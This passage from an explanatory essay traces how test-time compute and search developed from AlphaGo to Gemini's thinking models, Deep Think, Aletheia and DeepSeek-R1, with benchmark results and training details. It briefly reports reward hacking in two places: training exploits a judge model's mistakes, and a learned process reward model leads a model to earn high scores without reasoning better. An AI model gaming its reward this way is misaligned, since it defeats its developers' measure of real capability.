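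Snell's doctoral dissertation, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), cites AlphaGo as a precedent and identifies two practical limits. Longer thinking makes users wait, and a model that treats every question separately repeats work on related ones. One remedy it proposes is "sleep-time compute", in which the model studies a document or problem before anyone asks a question about it. On the training side, Snorkel AI's *Train to test scaling laws reading group* discusses whether developers are pretraining models suboptimally if they already know that those models will sample many answers in use.

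### Replications with open models

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* soon reported that, on the same 500 MATH questions, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion, and a model with 3 billion outperformed one with 70 billion.

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama using search with a 405-billion-parameter Llama that answered once. With the best search method for each setting, the small model solved 75.6% of the MATH questions, compared with 71.4% for the large one. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 problems, the small model solved nine and the large one solved seven. By the paper's count, the small model used about 225 times fewer operations in total, and almost all of the difference came from pretraining. That count excludes the compute used to train the PRMs, the largest of which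 had 72 billion parameters.

The results depended heavily on the PRM. Snell's team trained a PRM on its own model's solutions, whereas Liu and colleagues used public PRMs that had mostly learned from other models. With two of the four PRM families they tested, searching with an 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than a simple majority vote. Best-of-N usually worked better with these weaker PRMs because it uses the verifier only after a solution is complete, whereas a misleading score during a step-by-step search can eliminate a good solution before it is finished. Liu and colleagues did not test lookahead or MCTS, citing the inefficiency that Snell's team had reported, so their replication adds no evidence about AlphaGo's own search method.

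They also reported that the gains shrink as models improve. Search raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama's score on MATH from 26.0% to 66.2%, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen's only from 83.8% to 91.8%. Much of this difference arises because the larger model had fewer errors to remove. Search removed similar shares of their errors, 54% for the small model and 49% for the large one.

Training a model to reason at length worked better than searching among ordinary chains of thought, especially on harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen searching with a 72-billion-parameter PRM solved 91.0% of the MATH questions and 36.7% of the harder AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, solved 92.4% and 63.3% without any outside search. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributed roughly equal shares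 of the gain in Anthropic's Claude models to reasoning training and to extra compute at inference, but warned that its estimates were hard to interpret.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, December 2025) made a broader comparison. It tested eight open models on three AIME contests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that no method was best in every case. Widening the beam search did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The search chose text by the model's own probabilities, without a PRM, so this result does not contradict the gains that Snell's team found on harder questions. It suggests that the probability a model assigns to its own text is a poor guide for search.

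The study also compared short and long chains of thought on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1's shorter chains were more often correct on both easy and hard problems. Qwen3-32B's shorter chains did better on easy problems, but on hard ones its longer chains were correct 45% of the time, compared with 22% for the shorter ones. The value of more thinking therefore depended on how a model had been trained as well as on the problem.

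### Chess with and without search

Two other studies by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024 returned to chess. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions from 10 million games. The chess engine Stockfish had scored the moves, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The network learned to predict those scores and played the move it predicted would score highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, and was stronger than AlphaZero's networks playing without search.

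The network did not search during play, but its training data came from an engine that did. The engine produced about 15 billion scores at 50 milliseconds each, which is some 24 years of computing on a single processor. As with AlphaGo Zero, training gave the network much of the benefit of search, but not all of it, since AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move still rated about 200 points higher in the researchers' own tournament.

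In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text about chess and other board games so that it could replace the game engine during search. The model learned to predict the position after a move and estimate the value of each possible move. In the external version, a separate program ran MCTS and consulted the model at each step. In the internal version, the model learned to write out a search tree as text and then choose a move.

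Both versions played substantially better than the same model without search. The external version reached grandmaster level in chess, and the number of positions it examined was closer to a human player's than to a conventional engine's. In the internal version, the model did the whole search in the text it wrote before its move, and no outside program decided which branch to follow.

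## December 2024 to December 2026: Gemini's thinking models, Deep Think and the dispute over their ancestry

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Google's first model of this kind, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, followed in December, and the Gemini 2.5 models of 2025 made thinking a standard feature.

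Earlier Gemini models began answering immediately after the question. According to the Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this limited how much computation they could use on a problem. A thinking model writes intermediate text first. Each new token takes another pass through the network, and the model may make tens of thousands of passes before it answers. It learns when to stop thinking, and developers can also set a thinking budget, which caps the number of thinking tokens.

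### How Gemini learned to use the extra time

Jack Rae, then Google's technical lead for thinking in Gemini, described the training in a 2025 talk, which AI Engineer published as *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*. After pretraining, the model attempts many tasks and receives a positive or negative reward depending on whether it solved them. Nobody prescribes the intermediate steps. Rae said the team had been unsure whether this would work and how much structure to impose on the reasoning. In an early example about predicting integers, the model proposed a formula, tested it, found that it failed and tried another approach before giving its answer.

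The Gemini Team lists two sources of reward. For some tasks, a program can check the result, as it can in a game of Go. For others, a model judges the output. That model can make mistakes, and training can exploit them just as search exploited the errors of Snell's process reward model.

The team also varied the thinking budget on tests of competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and reported significantly higher accuracy with larger budgets. Comparing two successive models gives a rough idea of what thinking contributed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answered at once, scored 29.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.0%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, the score fell from 29.9% to 26.9%. The two models differ in other ways, including their training data, so the gain in mathematics cannot all be attributed to thinking. Still, the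 pattern is consistent with what Snell and colleagues expected, that extra computation helps most when a model already has the knowledge it needs.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to developers, businesses and consumers in October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), still has adjustable reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 53 points on a combined index of benchmarks, equal to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). But Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, so a longer chain of thought is not in itself a sign of better reasoning.

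### Deep Think and the 2025 Olympiad

Deep Think, a mode that Google announced in May 2025, explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before answering. Google calls this parallel thinking. It reduces the risk of using all the available computation on one bad idea, as a single chain of thought can. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) credits both parallel thinking and reinforcement learning (RL). According to a passage of the card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the extra RL used more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

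Rae illustrated the idea with an algebra problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The model began with a proof by contradiction, tried one approach using Rolle's theorem and another using Newton's inequalities, and then combined them into a correct proof. On that contest, he said, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed at about the 50th percentile of human participants and Deep Think at about the 65th.

In July 2025, an advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind reported a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and said the contest's coordinators had graded the solutions. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. In 2024, AlphaProof had needed human translations into Lean and two to three days per solution.

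The change also removed the exact verifier, Lean, which had checked each step. Deep Think instead had to write a convincing proof, which human graders judged afterwards. It did have access to a collection of good solutions to earlier mathematics problems, and its instructions included general hints about Olympiad questions.

Outside researchers, who had no access to Google's internal model, soon solved the same number of problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, checked and revised solutions. The pipeline solved five of the six problems, far more than the same models solved without it. Ordinary thinking models therefore already had much of the ability, and repeated checking was one way to use it.

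From August 2025, Google sold subscribers a weaker version of Deep Think. Google said that this version was faster and performed at bronze level on the same Olympiad, while the gold-medal model took hours to work through hard problems.

### What more computation bought Deep Think

In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), Google plotted scores against inference-time compute. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of Olympiad-level proof problems marked by human experts, scores rose steadily as compute increased by successive multiples. The January 2026 version reached about 90% and beat the July 2025 gold-medal version throughout. On a private set of doctoral-level exercises, the curve was much less regular. It started at zero, reached 30% early, then fluctuated before ending at about 38%.

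In Google's results, reproduced in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. The gap was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, where Deep Think scored 48.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 37.5%. One likely reason is that ARC puzzles come with solved examples, so the model can test a proposed rule before using it. It can't check its answer to an exam question about an obscure fact this way, and several lines of reasoning may all lack the same fact.

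For research problems, Google added more checking. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, used an internal version of Deep Think that followed its parallel exploration with a long sequence of verification calls. Human experts then checked the results. Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google built on Deep Think, puts the checking inside a loop:

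1. A generator writes a candidate solution.
2. A verifier, working in ordinary language, looks for flaws.
3. If the flaws are small, a reviser corrects them and sends the solution back to the verifier. If they are serious, the generator starts again.
4. The agent returns a solution that passes, or reports that it has failed.

Aletheia used less compute than Deep Think and scored slightly higher on the Olympiad proofs and about 46% on the doctoral exercises, so organising the work differently improved results more than extending it.

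The research results were more mixed. Google's researchers tried Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they classed 13 as resolved, five through seemingly new solutions and eight through existing solutions that the agent found in the literature. Luong and Mirrokni count four autonomous solutions and place three at the lowest of five levels of significance. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* treated the 700-problem test as a corrective to the more impressive individual results.

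Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians released from their current research in February 2026. Most assessors accepted its solutions to six of them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), while OpenAI's internal model solved about five. Aletheia also wrote a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

### Hassabis's account, and a change of leadership

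In his March 2026 essay marking ten years since the Lee Sedol match, Hassabis wrote that the 2025 Olympiad result came from "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". He added that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo and ..." to reason across text, images and other kinds of data, but he did not say which techniques.

He also expected the combination of Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools to prove critical for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By world models he meant Gemini's learned understanding of how the physical world works, and his example of a tool was AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He had described a similar plan to Patel in 2024, and two years later he still described the full combination as something to come.

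Hassabis also counts AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, among AlphaGo's descendants. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs are then changed further. Hassabis likens this to AlphaGo's search for the best move and calls a new method of multiplying matrices AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment", after AlphaGo's most famous move. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a trial on 67 mathematics problems, in which AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. It also found an optimal arrangement for the tiling problem that Deep Think had failed to solve at the 2025 Olympiad, though a full solution also requires a proof that no better arrangement exists. Like AlphaGo, AlphaEvolve uses scores to direct its search, but it needs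 an evaluator for each problem, and its search results are not used to retrain the language model.

On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and said that AGI was "close at hand", according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's technology chief, took charge of its research and Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked the restructuring to delayed models and a series of departures. Hassabis's essay therefore gives the view of the laboratory's head at the time, but it predates Gemini 4. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted Google's strongest model for its cybersecurity and "long horizon capabilities", meaning its ability to work on long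 tasks.

### Three things called search

Whether Gemini descends from AlphaGo depends partly on what counts as search. People use the word for three different procedures:

| Procedure | How it directs the computation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit tree | A program compares estimated values and can return to a neglected branch | AlphaGo, AlphaProof |
| Parallel attempts | Several attempts proceed side by side, and a vote, verifier or model selects or combines the results | AlphaCode 2, Gemini Ultra's vote over 32 chains |
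| Backtracking in one chain | The model writes down an idea, finds a fault and tries another | Gemini's thinking models, DeepSeek-R1 |

A parallel system may give a hopeless attempt as much computation as a promising one. AlphaGo's tree search avoids this by shifting computation toward more promising moves during the search. Backtracking within a single chain of reasoning can also redirect computation, but only if the model detects an error.

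The Gemini 2.5 report compares single and parallel attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.6% of the tasks with a single attempt and 67.2% when it could make several and select one. The smaller 2.5 Flash went from 48.9% to 60.3%, slightly above the larger model's single-attempt score. Both models were already thinking within each attempt, so searching across attempts added to the search within each one.

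Deep Think combines parallel attempts with backtracking inside each chain. Woodruff and colleagues write that exploring and combining several solutions "aligns with prior research" on tree-based search in mathematical reasoning. This is the closest Google's researchers come to stating the connection in technical terms, but they claim only a similarity and do not say that Deep Think builds a tree or uses a value function.

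One of their case studies did use a tree search. To calculate the radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space, the researchers put Gemini inside a program that searched over ways to derive the answer. Gemini proposed a solution and wrote code to check it numerically, and the program used the errors to eliminate invalid branches. This is much closer to AlphaGo than a chain of thought is, but the researchers built the search around Gemini, for a problem whose answers a computer could test.

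### DeepSeek's failed attempt to copy AlphaGo

The best evidence against a necessary link with AlphaGo comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 it reported that plain reinforcement learning had produced strong reasoning without a search tree or a value function. Its researchers had a model called R1-Zero answer each question several times, and used fixed rules to reward correct answers in the right format. They then gave each answer a training score of

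(r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is that answer's reward. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, it scores about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training makes the text of high-scoring answers more likely. The group average replaces a value function here, because it shows how well the model usually does on that question.

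R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and a majority vote over many answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-R1, whose training also included written examples of reasoning, scored 79.8%. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) attributes this result to the model's long chains of thought.

DeepSeek's team had also tried to follow AlphaGo and AlphaZero more closely. They divided answers into steps, searched among the steps using MCTS guided by a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the answers they found. They gave two main reasons why this failed to produce steady improvement. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and when they limited the number of branches at each position, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also influenced every step, so its mistakes damaged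 the whole answer, and they found it hard to train one that was accurate enough.

They had similar trouble with process reward models (PRMs). It is often unclear where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins, or whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned PRM also leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to earn high scores without reasoning better, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation.

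AlphaProof avoided most of these problems because Lean defines the steps and rejects invalid ones. DeepSeek's failure is therefore stronger evidence about searching in ordinary language than about tree search in general. Its researchers cautioned that others might make the methods work, and they found that MCTS could improve answers at inference with a value model they had already trained. They could not reproduce AlphaGo Zero's cycle of training a network on its own search, and Google has described no equivalent in Gemini's training.

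Gemini more closely resembles the 2016 AlphaGo's RL-trained policy network, which learned from the results of complete games much as Gemini and R1 learn from the outcomes of complete attempts. AlphaGo's developers suspected that RL had narrowed the network's choices too much for it to guide a search well. Parallel thinking could face the same difficulty, since several chains add little if RL has taught the model to start them all in the same way. But researchers used learning from final outcomes long before AlphaGo, so this resemblance does not establish that Gemini inherited the method from AlphaGo.

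### A new way of scaling, or older methods renamed?

Rae presented thinking as a new way to improve models, alongside larger pretraining runs and better human feedback. A bigger network uses more computation on every question, whereas a thinking model can use a little on an easy question and thousands of times more on a hard one. In the talk AI Engineer published, he said that gains in these areas multiply, so a better base model also makes thinking more effective. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the arrival of inference-time scaling a "paradigm shift".

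Rae's supporting chart shows reasoning scores rising with test-time compute across successive Gemini releases, but the later models were also better trained. The thinking-budget experiments are stronger evidence because they vary the computation within a single model. AlphaGo was already using more computation on harder positions in 2016, so the newer achievement is teaching a model to use that computation to reason in ordinary language, across many subjects, without giving it a search procedure.

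The case for continuity with older methods is stronger for Deep Think. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* noted that researchers had already tried Self-Consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, and Tree-of-Thought, which has a model propose and evaluate branching steps. Google's own 2023 vote over 32 chains closely resembled Self-Consistency. The Decoder identified the difference as Deep Think's added reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make productive use of its parallel paths.

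That training has since spread beyond Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists RL with multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data for the ordinary model. Training methods first used for a compute-heavy mode can therefore improve the model that answers everyday questions, which makes it harder to attribute later gains to inference-time compute alone.

Google's descriptions of Deep Think leave out the details that would settle its relation to AlphaGo. They omit the number of parallel chains, when the chains exchange information, how the system chooses among conflicting results and whether a learned value function scores unfinished chains. If a value function does score them, and the system moves computation towards the most promising ones, Deep Think is close to AlphaGo's tree search. If the chains run separately until a final step merges them, it is closer to AlphaCode 2 and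 the 2023 vote, with a model trained by RL to do the merging.
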